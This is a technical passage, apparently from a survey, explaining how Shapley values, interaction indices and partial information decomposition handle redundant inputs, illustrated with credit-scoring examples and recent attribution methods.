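Reporting only the inputs that meet a fixed threshold can leave out every copy. If the threshold is 0.2, five copies are reported because each scores 0.2, but six copies score 0.17 each and are all omitted, although together they account for the entire refusal.

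Copies can also change which input ranks first. Suppose living in a high-default district adds 0.6 to a refused applicant's risk score and an unpaid debt adds 0.4, each regardless of the other. If the model has one location field, location scores 0.6 and ranks first. If it has two location fields and adds the 0.6 when either is 1, each scores 0.3 and the debt ranks first. The model's output is the same in both cases, so a lender could truthfully list the debt as its most influential criterion just because it stores location twice. The two location scores still add up to 0.6 in this example, but the auditor has to know which columns to add.

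### Marginal and conditional scores

So far, the absent inputs have come from a fixed baseline. The other two value functions described earlier use the data instead:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the applicant's values for the inputs in $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent inputs. The marginal (or interventional) version fills in the absent inputs without regard to the known ones, while the conditional (or observational) version fills them in using only cases that match the known inputs.

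Suppose half of the lender's applicants are at (0,0) and half at (1,1). If the auditor knows only that the district is 1, the marginal version fills in income as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so $v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 f(1,0) + \tfrac12 f(1,1)$. The conditional version uses the fact that everyone in a high-default district has a low income, so $v(\{1\}) = f(1,1) = 1$. Both versions start from the average output, ½, and divide the remaining ½ between the two inputs.

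| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | (1, 0) | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| $f = x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |
| Mean, OR or AND | (½, ½) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |

The conditional scores are the same for all five models because they depend only on outputs at (0,0) and (1,1), where the models agree. Income gets ¼ even when the model returns $x_1$ and never uses income. An auditor could compute these scores from the lender's log without access to the model, so the scores provide no information about the model beyond what is already in the log.

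*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants, including one that draws every absent input separately and so breaks the links among the absent inputs too. In the credit example, this variant starts from the average output over all four combinations, which is ¾ for OR, ½ for the mean and ¼ for AND. Each input then scores ⅛ under OR, ¼ under the mean and ⅜ under AND. The scores differ between the three models only because the total to be divided is different in each.

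### Should an input get credit if the model never reads it?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) say no in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using the model $f = x_1$ with an exact copy as their example. They assume that an explanation should treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, and they distinguish the applicant's actual income from the number in the model's income slot. An auditor can change that number without changing the applicant, and so needs no theory of how income and address affect each other in the world.

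Setting the district by hand leaves the distribution of income unchanged, and the marginal version averages over that distribution. Conditioning on the district also shifts income, so the change in output mixes the effects of both. Finally, they require that an input score zero if the function doesn't depend on it. In their example, the conditional version gives the unread copy a score of $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is ¼ for an applicant at (1,1) and −¼ for one at (0,0).

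This is consistent with Shapley's guarantee that an input which never contributes gets zero credit. The guarantee applies to contributions to $v$, not to $f$. Under the conditional value function, income does contribute, because learning that the applicant has a low income raises the expected score from ½ to 1.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite requirement, that two inputs' scores should become equal as one input turns into a copy of the other. It argues that exact Shapley values do not meet this requirement in general. The baseline and marginal scores for $f = x_1$ certainly don't, since the district keeps all the credit however closely income tracks it. That is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model reads the address field.

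Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They object to marginal values because computing them requires the model's output for unrealistic inputs. If a third input is always the product of the first two, filling it in at random produces rows that break this rule. Such rows don't occur in the training data, so the model's output for them may be an accident of how it extrapolates. The output may also be deliberately designed. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that a common SHAP estimator uses, so the explanations make the models look fair.

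With exact copies, though, the five models differ only on the unrealistic inputs, so an auditor who refuses to use them cannot tell which copy the model reads. How much that matters depends on whether such inputs could occur. If the refused applicant finds a better job and stays at her address, she will be at (1,0), and the lender will have to score her. But if two columns should contain the same loan amount, and one contains 5,000 euros and the other 20 cents, that could only be a data error, so the model's response matters much less.

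Conditional values avoid this problem but have two others. First, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distributions are usually unknown, so the analyst has to approximate them. With $d$ inputs, there are up to $2^d$ of them. Second, the scores depend on which columns the analyst includes, even if the model doesn't read them all.

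Kumar and colleagues derive this second effect for an input $B$ with an exact copy $C$, alongside another input $A$. Writing $\Delta(A, B)$ for what $A$ adds once $B$ is known, they get the following conditional scores:

| Input | Without $C$ | With $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $\tfrac12\Delta(A,\varnothing)+\tfrac12\Delta(A,B)$ | $\tfrac13\Delta(A,\varnothing)+\tfrac23\Delta(A,B)$ |
| $B$ | $\tfrac12\Delta(B,\varnothing)+\tfrac12\Delta(B,A)$ | $\tfrac13\Delta(B,\varnothing)+\tfrac16\Delta(B,A)$ |

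Suppose $A$ is a missed payment and $B$ is living in a high-default district. Each applies to half the applicants, independently of the other, and the model refuses anyone with both. For a refused applicant, $A$ and $B$ each get a Shapley value of 0.375. If the analyst adds a second district column, $C$, that duplicates $B$, the missed payment rises to 0.417 and the two district columns get 0.167 each. Their sum, 0.333, is less than the district's original value. If $B$ is a protected attribute and $C$ is an innocuous column that matches it, a fairness audit that includes $C$ can give different numbers from one that omits it, even though the model is the same.

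Kumar and colleagues discuss one remedy that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the cents column is computed from the euros column, the euros column then receives all the credit. The right order is less clear for postcode and income, since each may influence the other.

### Matching the value function to the audit question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general, because people want explanations for different purposes. A refused applicant wants to know what would change this model's output, while a biologist who trains a model on gene data wants to learn about the genes and may not care about that particular model.

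They tested the first case with a logistic regression trained on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten inputs to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster than the conditional one. It had to do at least as well, because in a linear model an input's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that input is set to its average. The experiment therefore shows how far conditional scores can mislead an applicant, but it isn't independent evidence for marginal scores.

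For the second case, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated inputs. The researchers identified more of the 40 genes with conditional values than with marginal values, because conditional values spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But marginal values did about as well when the researchers switched to elastic net, a regression method that shares weight among correlated inputs. Training that model took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

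Conditional values can mislead about the data too. According to *cc-Shapley*, they can produce spurious associations even with only two features. One source is collider bias, in which two unrelated causes of the same effect appear related once the effect is known. The paper's proposed correction requires knowing which variables cause which.

For an audit of a deployed model, the value functions fit different questions.

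- Baseline values fit a comparison with one named reference case, such as an applicant whom the lender accepted.
- Marginal values fit questions about how the output responds when someone changes what is in a field. Sarpong and Commey recommend them for debugging and for finding out how a model works.
- Conditional values fit questions about what a fact about the applicant reveals about the model's output, whether or not the model reads that fact.

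Under the German ban on address data, for example, an auditor checking whether the score uses the postcode field would want marginal values, because the conditional value of postcode could be large even for a lender that uses only declared income, which the ban allows. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a model of five-year mortality that had no access to body mass index. The index got no marginal credit, but it got conditional credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. They suggest using conditional credit to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute, but note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

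Neither version can show that an input was necessary or sufficient, because both give OR and AND the same scores. Sarpong and Commey also agree that anyone presenting Shapley values should state which value function they used. Readers may not notice if it is the wrong function. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested explanations on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None of the Shapley variants made participants' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident.

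### Replacing the average with the minimum

In Zheng and Raskutti's example of a three-variable chain, the first variable has a positive Shapley value even though it adds nothing once the third is known. They designed MinShap to detect such inputs by taking an input's smallest contribution over all orders instead of the average. Unlike the value functions above, their $V(S)$ measures how well the best model that uses only the inputs in $S$ can predict the outcome. MinShap in this form therefore describes the data, like the retraining methods in the previous section, and not the lender's existing model.

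If the chain's first variable and each noise term have variance 1, the three variables explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance on their own. How much each one adds depends on its place in the order. Each variable comes first in two of the six possible orders, second in two and last in two.

| Variable | Adds if first | Adds if second | Adds if last | Average (Shapley value) | Minimum (MinShap) |
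|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0 after either of the others | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 1 after $X_1$, 0 after $X_3$ | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 3 | 2 after $X_1$, 1 after $X_2$ | 1 | 11/6 | 1 |

MinShap keeps only $X_3$, which is correct, because the other two have nothing to add once $X_3$ is known.

The result is less helpful with two exact copies. Whichever copy comes first contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, so both have a minimum of zero. An analyst who dropped every input with a zero would lose all the information the copies share. Zheng and Raskutti don't discuss this case, but it falls outside their assumptions. Choosing inputs one at a time gives the smallest sufficient set only if that set is unique, and here either copy would do. A zero from MinShap means only that one can drop that input if the others stay.

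The method also relies on null monotonicity, which means that if an input adds nothing to some set of inputs, it must add nothing to any larger set that contains them. Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying MinShap to a model's own outputs, but acknowledge that the condition can fail there. It fails in the AND model, where the district adds nothing to the baseline by itself but adds 1 once income is present. Taking the minimum would give both inputs zero under AND, although both were necessary. These are the same scores it gives under OR, where neither input was necessary.

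MinShap's reported results for choosing inputs from data are mostly good. In simulations with 20 inputs and 3,000 records, it selected inputs more accurately than leave-one-out retraining and was more consistent between runs. In the linear test, the average overlap between two runs' selections was 0.98 for MinShap and 0.71 for leave-one-out. But with neural networks and only 1,000 records, MinShap's overlap fell to 0.57 in a test where some inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Leave-one-out had an overlap of 0.94 in that test, though it consistently selected many irrelevant inputs. MinShap also missed more of the relevant inputs when data were scarce.

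### Disagreement that comes from sampling

Two analysts can get different SHAP rankings for the same model and applicant, because most SHAP software estimates the values from a random sample of reference cases, called the background. This disagreement is easy to mistake for an effect of redundancy.

Suppose the deployed model in the credit example is the mean of the two inputs. Each input's marginal score for the applicant at (1,1) is then $\tfrac12(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of background cases in which that input is 1. If the inputs are exact copies, they have the same $q$ in every sample, so their scores tie. If they are noisy copies, one sample of 100 cases might contain 52 people from high-default districts and 49 with low incomes. District would then score 0.240 and income 0.255, but another sample could easily reverse the order. A larger background makes such reversals rarer unless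 the true scores are tied, but it doesn't change how the model combines the two inputs.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often estimates disagree, using four public datasets, two of them on credit, and five types of model. In some runs they kept the model fixed and drew five backgrounds of 100 cases. In others they kept the background settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds.

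The disagreement was worst on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset on borrowers who fall behind on payments. With a neural network held fixed, the top input differed across the five runs in 67.7 percent of the 9,000 test cases. Any two runs gave different top inputs 42.9 percent of the time. The software evaluated all 1,024 subsets of the dataset's ten inputs, so the choice of background was the main remaining source of variation. On two smaller datasets, any two runs gave different top inputs 4.4 percent of the time for German Credit and 5.9 percent for Diabetes.

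Runs disagreed less when they used more background cases. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs had different top-three inputs in 49 percent of comparisons with 100 cases, but in only 19 percent with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training cases reduced disagreement to roughly zero. On German Credit, the neural networks' top three still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of comparisons with the full background. That dataset has 16 inputs and therefore 65,536 subsets of inputs, of which the software used at most 1,024.

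Caraker and colleagues found that changing the model caused far more instability than changing the background. Hwang and colleagues generally found the same on their two small datasets, but the reverse on the two large ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that keeping the same model makes its SHAP ranking stable. Hwang and colleagues didn't vary the correlation between inputs, so their study can't show how much of the disagreement came from redundancy. Inputs with nearly equal scores would make rankings more fragile whether or not they were copies.

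Switching to conditional values didn't eliminate the problem. On Diabetes, the top input for the same neural network varied across five runs in 10.1 percent of cases with conditional estimates and 13.9 percent with marginal ones. Replacing the random background with a fixed number of typical cases found by clustering made the runs agree much more closely, but it also changed the value function. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the clustered background produced a different top three inputs from the full background in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for random backgrounds.

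## What interaction indices add to Shapley values

The refused applicant's Shapley values are the same whether the model computes the mean, OR or AND of its inputs. An interaction index can distinguish these models because it measures how much one input's effect changes when another input is present.

### The index for two inputs

The calculation starts from the discrete derivative. For inputs $i$ and $j$, and a set $T$ of other inputs that are already known, it is

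$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

When the model has only two inputs, $T$ is empty and the discrete derivative is itself the interaction index, $I$. Regrouping the terms gives

$$I = \bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding the district last, which is also the effect of removing it while keeping income. The second is the effect of adding the district alone.

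| Model | District added last | District added alone | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ also have an index of 0, but their Shapley values already distinguish them. For two inputs, the Shapley values, the index and the baseline output $v(\varnothing)$ together determine every value of $v$. An auditor who has only these can work out what the model returns at (1,0) from $v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing) = \phi_1 - \tfrac12 I$, and at (0,1) from the same formula with $\phi_2$. For OR, the difference is ½ + ½ = 1 in both cases.

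*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) interprets a negative index as redundancy, a positive one as complementarity and zero as no interaction on average. This interpretation works for the refusal, where each input can only raise the risk score. It fails for an approved applicant whose inputs are both 0 if the baseline values are both 1. Under OR, changing one input from 1 to 0 leaves the score at 1, and changing both lowers it to 0. The index is again −1, which would indicate redundancy, but the approval required both inputs to be 0.

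A negative index can also mean that the second input reverses the effect of the first. For example, a model that returns 1 only when exactly one of two marks is present has an index of −2 at (1,1). Redundancy means that an input has a smaller effect when added last than when added alone, so it is safer to report both effects alongside the index.

### Three copies and three indices

With more inputs, the discrete derivative depends on which others are present, so an index has to average over these contexts. The Shapley interaction index of a set $S$ is

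$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|S|-|T|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T),$$

where

$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

For a single input this is the Shapley value. For a pair, $\Delta_S$ is the four-term expression above.

Suppose a model returns the OR of three copies of an input, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. For any two copies, the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when the third is absent. When the third is present, the output is 1 regardless of the pair's values, so the derivative is 0. The Shapley interaction index weights the two contexts equally, so each pair scores −½.

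*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) and *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) proposed two later indices that treat the same model differently. Both require the analyst to choose a maximum order, the size of the largest set that gets a score. With a maximum order of 2, the scores are as follows.

| Index | Each copy | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
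|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | −2/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 5/6 | −1/2 | 1 |

The scores differ because the indices satisfy different axioms. Shapley's four axioms allow only one score for a single input, but many interaction indices satisfy versions of all four, so each proposal needs a further condition to determine a unique index.

The Shapley interaction index uses a recursive axiom, which requires the interaction between $i$ and $j$ to equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present, minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always absent. For the three copies, that is 0 − ½ = −½. Adding these pairwise scores to the three Shapley values no longer gives the change in output, because the Shapley values already account for all of it.

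The Shapley-Taylor index makes the scores sum to the total again. It also adds a rule about pure interactions, in which the output changes only if every input in some set is present. Under this rule, sets below the maximum order get no credit for a larger pure interaction. A single copy therefore scores 1, its effect when added alone, and the pair scores must sum to the remaining −2.

Faith-Shap also keeps the total, but it uses weighted least squares to choose scores so that the sum over any set and its subsets matches the model's output for that set as closely as possible. Here the sums are 5/6 for one copy and 7/6 for two, while the true output is 1 for both. Shapley-Taylor is exact for one copy but gives 4/3 for two.

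For pairs, the indices differ in the total weight they give to each value of $t$, the number of other inputs present. The Shapley interaction index gives every value the same weight. Shapley-Taylor's weight is proportional to $d-1-t$, so it favours contexts with few other inputs. Faith-Shap's is proportional to $(t+1)(d-t-1)$, which is largest when about half of the other inputs are present.

These weights can change the sign of a pairwise score. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people that pays nothing unless at least two take part. With two or more, it pays one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair because some pairs do not cooperate. The discrete derivative for two people is +1.9 when nobody else takes part, −1.1 with one other person and −0.1 with two or more others. The pairwise score is 0 for the Shapley interaction index, +0.1 for Shapley-Taylor and −0.091 for Faith-Shap.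 Tsai and colleagues consider −0.1 the intuitive answer because it is the amount deducted for each pair. Someone who wanted to know whether the first two people to take part help each other might reasonably prefer a positive score.

Adding more copies shrinks the pairwise scores, as it does Shapley values. For the OR of $k$ copies, each pair scores $-1/(k-1)$ under the Shapley interaction index, $-2/k$ under Shapley-Taylor and $-6/(k(k+1))$ under Faith-Shap. With ten copies, the scores are about −0.11, −0.20 and −0.05, so a report that lists only large interactions could leave out all 45 pairs.

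### Larger sets and opposite effects

Scoring all three copies as one set does not solve this problem. The third-order derivative is the change in a pair's derivative when the third input is added. Under three-way OR, the pair's derivative rises from −1 to 0. Under three-way AND, two inputs do nothing until the third is present, so the pair's derivative rises from 0 to 1. The third-order Shapley interaction is therefore +1 for both models, and its sign cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy, where inputs achieve more together than separately. The signs of the pairwise scores can, since the scores are −½ for OR and +½ for AND.

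For OR, the highest-order interaction also changes sign with each added copy. It is −1 for two copies, +1 for three and −1 for four. Pelegrina and colleagues accept that the index has a clear meaning for pairs but is not straightforward to interpret for three or more inputs.

Another approach adds a separate kind of term for OR. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) splits a model's output into AND terms and OR terms and looks for the mixture with the fewest terms. Describing the OR of three copies of an input then takes one OR term, whereas using only AND terms takes seven, with positive signs for the single copies, negative signs for the pairs and a positive sign for all three together.

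The split is not unique, however. We can write "$x_1$ or $x_2$" as a single OR term, or as $x_1$ plus $x_2$ minus an AND term, and both are correct for every input. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) identifies this ambiguity as a considerable source of uncertainty in the interactions that the method extracts. The OR description is shorter and easier to read, but that isn't evidence that the model computes an OR internally.

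Averaging over contexts can hide an interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority function as an example. In credit, this could be a rule that refuses anyone with at least two of three warning marks. If the third mark is absent, the first two are complementary and their derivative is +1. If it is present, either of the first two is enough for refusal, and the derivative is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair, and Faith-Shap also gives 0. Shapley-Taylor gives +1/3 because it puts more weight on the empty context, where the third mark is absent.

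Removing any one mark from an applicant who has all three changes nothing, yet two of the indices give each pair of marks an interaction of zero. They average the pair's two derivatives, which are +1 without the third mark and −1 with it. An auditor would do better to report both derivatives than their average. The third-order Shapley interaction is −2, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call "non-intuitive".

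### Redundant data or a redundant rule

Interaction scores also depend on the value function. A model that simply adds its inputs, $f=x_1+x_2$, has no interaction in its formula. If half the applicants are at (0,0) and half at (1,1), the marginal and conditional versions give an applicant at (1,1) these values:

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Index |
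|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Under the conditional version, the first input reveals the second, so learning the second adds nothing. The score is negative because the two inputs are related among the applicants, not because of how the model adds them.

In all five credit models, when the two inputs are exact copies, the conditional index for a refused applicant is −½, even for AND and the model that never reads income. The marginal index is −½ for OR, +½ for AND and 0 for the other three. The conditional index detects statistical redundancy, which an auditor can already see in the lender's log, so an auditor who wants to know whether either input alone was enough needs the baseline or marginal index.

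Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use the conditional version to distinguish two kinds of interaction. They compute the pair's discrete derivative for each applicant, then take its covariance with the model's output across the whole population. The interaction is synergistic if the covariance is positive and redundant if it is negative. In the additive example, the derivative is −1 for applicants whose output is 2 and +1 for those whose output is 0, so the covariance is −1 and the interaction is redundant. Using the whole population avoids the problem that an individual applicant's score can change sign between someone the lender refuses and someone it approves.

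But this definition captures only statistical redundancy. When inputs are independent, the covariance equals the variance of the derivative, which can't be negative, so OR counts as "synergistic", just like AND. Two smoke detectors in separate rooms would count as synergistic even though either can set off the alarm.

Enouen and Liu also prove that one can answer every question about a class of models from Shapley values only if the class has no interactions in this conditional sense. Faith-Shap has the same limitation for interactions above its maximum order. They stress that neither method can distinguish synergistic interactions from redundant ones. They suggest training an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input. If it is as accurate as the original model, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset.

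Redundant inputs weaken this check. An additive model that returns the mean of district and income matches OR and AND on every record in the lender's log, so the check would pass whichever one the lender had deployed. This fits another of Enouen and Liu's theorems, that additive models can represent functions with conditional interactions once the inputs are correlated.

Correlated data can also lead a model to learn a redundant rule. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained a random forest on Boston house prices and found that most of the influential pairs of inputs were substitutes. When a predicted price was below average, for instance, the individual effects were negative and the pairwise interactions positive. They suspect that correlation between the inputs caused this. Since they replaced absent inputs with fixed averages, correlation could not have entered through the value function, as it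 does in the additive example, and would have had to affect what the forest learned.

### Estimating interactions in long prompts

Exact interaction scores, like exact Shapley values, require the model's output for every subset of inputs, which means about 34 million outputs for 25 inputs. The number of scores also grows with the size of the sets scored, since 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs but about 75 million sets of five. *shapiq* (2024) introduced a software package for computing Shapley interactions, but its benchmarks had at most 20 inputs, according to *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025).

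SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It hides chosen sets of words or sentences and records how likely the language model still is to produce its original answer. It chooses the sets using an error-correcting code, so that each important combination leaves a pattern in the outputs that an algorithm can decode. The result is a short formula that predicts the output for any set of hidden inputs, and interaction indices can be calculated from it. On long inputs, the formula reconstructed outputs up to 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score inputs only individually. The method can fail if many combinations matter.

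SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the language model for 100 inputs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number roughly tenfold by fitting boosted trees to the model's outputs. They found that in language models an important large combination of inputs usually contains important smaller ones, and their method uses this pattern. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) presented ProxySHAP, which had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, often by orders of magnitude.

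ProxySHAP also calculates interactions from trees. Two inputs get a score of zero if they never appear on the same path through a tree, so a zero may just mean that the trees missed the interaction. ProxySHAP can correct such errors using the difference between the trees' predictions and the real outputs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 inputs or very large numbers of runs, because otherwise it can add more noise than it removes.

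### Whether the estimates reveal redundancy

The evidence that SPEX and ProxySPEX find redundancy comes from examples. Kang and colleagues found negative interactions between parts of a dog in a picture of a dog with a basketball, which they interpret as redundancy. Butler and colleagues treated training images as the inputs and found interactions between near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Both findings are plausible, but neither paper reports what share of known redundant inputs its method recovered. ProxySHAP's error figures measure how close its estimates are to the exact indices, which can be zero or positive even when inputs are redundant.

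SPEX's main comparison with human judgement used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. SPEX recovered more of the sentences people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. In one text of 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. The comparison tests synergy, because a reader has to combine these facts. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also objects that the human annotations are a flat set, which does not match the logical combinations SPEX produces.

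Random masking makes it hard to detect a fact with many copies. If each input is hidden half the time, all $k$ copies of a fact are hidden together in only one mask in $2^k$. ProxySPEX's largest experiments used $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ inputs, or about 5,300 for 100 sentences. A fact stated in four sentences would be fully hidden in about 330 of those masks, but one stated in ten would be fully hidden in only about five. The fitted formula could miss the fact stated ten times and still predict almost every output.

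In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) ran a more direct test by planting redundant words in the inputs of models that choose among options supplied by the user. Brom divided each text into at most eight units, so every subset could be calculated exactly. Pairwise Shapley interactions detected the redundancy with a macro F1 score of 0.901, where 1 is perfect. A simpler test, the sign of a unit's effect when added last minus its effect when added alone, scored 0.773. With more than two units, this difference combines a unit's interactions with all the others, which may explain the lower score. The results supported the method only for identifying redundant evidence, not unique or synergistic evidence.

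Brom also found that single units and pairs were enough to describe these short texts. A formula fitted using only those terms explained a median of 86 to 93 percent of the variation across subsets for the open-weight models. But taking the derivatives at the empty set, without fitting, and dropping all terms involving more than two units did worse than predicting the average. The OR of four copies shows why. Each copy adds 1 and each of the six pairs subtracts 1, so the shortened formula predicts −2 when all four are present, while the true output is 1.

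At this scale, exact calculation needed a median of 64 model runs per decision, and Brom put the cost for one commercial model at about $0.0006. But for texts of more than eight words, the units were stretches of neighbouring words. If two copies of a fact fall in the same stretch, the calculation treats them as one input and cannot show that they are redundant.

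## Measuring shared information with partial information decomposition

Interaction indices describe how inputs combine to produce a particular output. Across a whole population of applicants, partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that two inputs carry about a target into four parts: a redundant part that either input supplies, a unique part for each input, and a synergistic part that only the two together supply.

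### Entropy, mutual information and interaction information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an output $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

If a lender refuses half its applicants, the decision has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin toss. If it refuses one in five, the entropy is only 0.722 bits, because a guess of "approved" will usually be right.

The mutual information between an input and the output is the average reduction in this uncertainty for someone who learns the input:

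$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

The mutual information between an input and the output $Y$ ranges from zero, when they are independent, to the entropy of $Y$, when the input fully determines it. Conditional mutual information, $I(Y;X_1\mid X_2)$, is the information $X_1$ adds about $Y$ when $X_2$ is already known.

One can build an interaction index from these quantities. If $v(S)$ is the information that the inputs in $S$ carry about the output, the discrete derivative for two inputs is

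$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) - I(Y;X_1) - I(Y;X_2).$$

This quantity, the interaction information, can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as an amount of information. To solve this problem, Williams and Beer (2010) introduced PID in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. They explained that for two inputs, interaction information is the synergy minus the redundancy, so the two can cancel.

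For example, suppose two credit bureaus both report whether an applicant lives in a high-default district, and each adds a different yes-or-no flag. The three facts are independent, and each is true of half the applicants. The model's output records whether the district is high-default and whether the two flags disagree. Either bureau's file alone shows whether the district is high-default, which is 1 bit of redundancy. Only the two files together show whether the flags disagree, which is 1 bit of synergy. The interaction information is 0, the same as if each file had supplied one separate bit.

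### Four parts but only three equations

Write Red for the redundant part, Un₁ and Un₂ for the unique parts and Syn for the synergistic part. They have to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
I(Y;X_1) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1,\\
I(Y;X_2) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2,\\
I(Y;X_1,X_2) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because any information $X_1$ gives about $Y$ by itself is either also available from $X_2$ or not. Subtracting the second line from the third gives $I(Y;X_1\mid X_2) = \text{Un}_1 + \text{Syn}$. The information an input adds when it is included last is therefore its unique information plus the synergy.

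Three equations can't determine four unknowns. Subtracting 0.1 bits from each unique part of any solution and adding 0.1 bits to both the redundancy and the synergy gives another set of values that satisfies all three equations. Analysts therefore have to define one of the parts separately, and most choose redundancy.

Requiring every part of the decomposition to be nonnegative limits the choice of redundancy measure. Redundancy must then be at least $I(Y;X_1)+I(Y;X_2)-I(Y;X_1,X_2)$, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$ (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026, *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*). When these limits coincide, every nonnegative PID gives the same answer. This happens if one input carries no information about the output, or none beyond what the other carries.

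### Three definitions of redundancy

When the limits are far apart, the choice of definition matters. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Three of these approaches are common.

- Williams and Beer take each possible output in turn, find the smaller of the two amounts of information that the inputs give about it, and average over the outputs.
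- Minimum mutual information (MMI) takes the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$.
- Bertschinger and colleagues start with unique information. They consider every joint distribution in which each input keeps its own relationship with the output, while the relationship between the inputs may change. The unique information of $X_1$ is the smallest value of $I(Y;X_1\mid X_2)$ among these distributions.

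An example from Williams and Beer separates redundant, unique and synergistic information. In lending terms, a model refuses applicants with a missed payment, refers those with an incomplete form to a member of staff, and approves those with neither. Each group makes up a third of applicants, and nobody has both a missed payment and an incomplete form. Each input alone provides 0.918 bits about the outcome, and together they provide all 1.585 bits needed to determine it.

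| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each mark | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| MMI | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 |

Each mark always reduces the three possible outcomes to two or fewer. Going from three to two provides 0.585 bits of information, so that much counts as shared under Williams and Beer's definition.

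MMI counts all the information from the two marks as shared because each mark provides the same amount. But the marks provide different information, because a missed payment identifies refusals and an incomplete form identifies referrals.

Bertschinger and colleagues' definition leaves only one joint distribution to consider, because the outcome determines both marks. The unique information of a missed payment is therefore the information it adds once the form is known. For the two thirds of applicants with a complete form, the payment record resolves the remaining 1 bit of uncertainty between approval and refusal, so the unique information is 0.667 bits.

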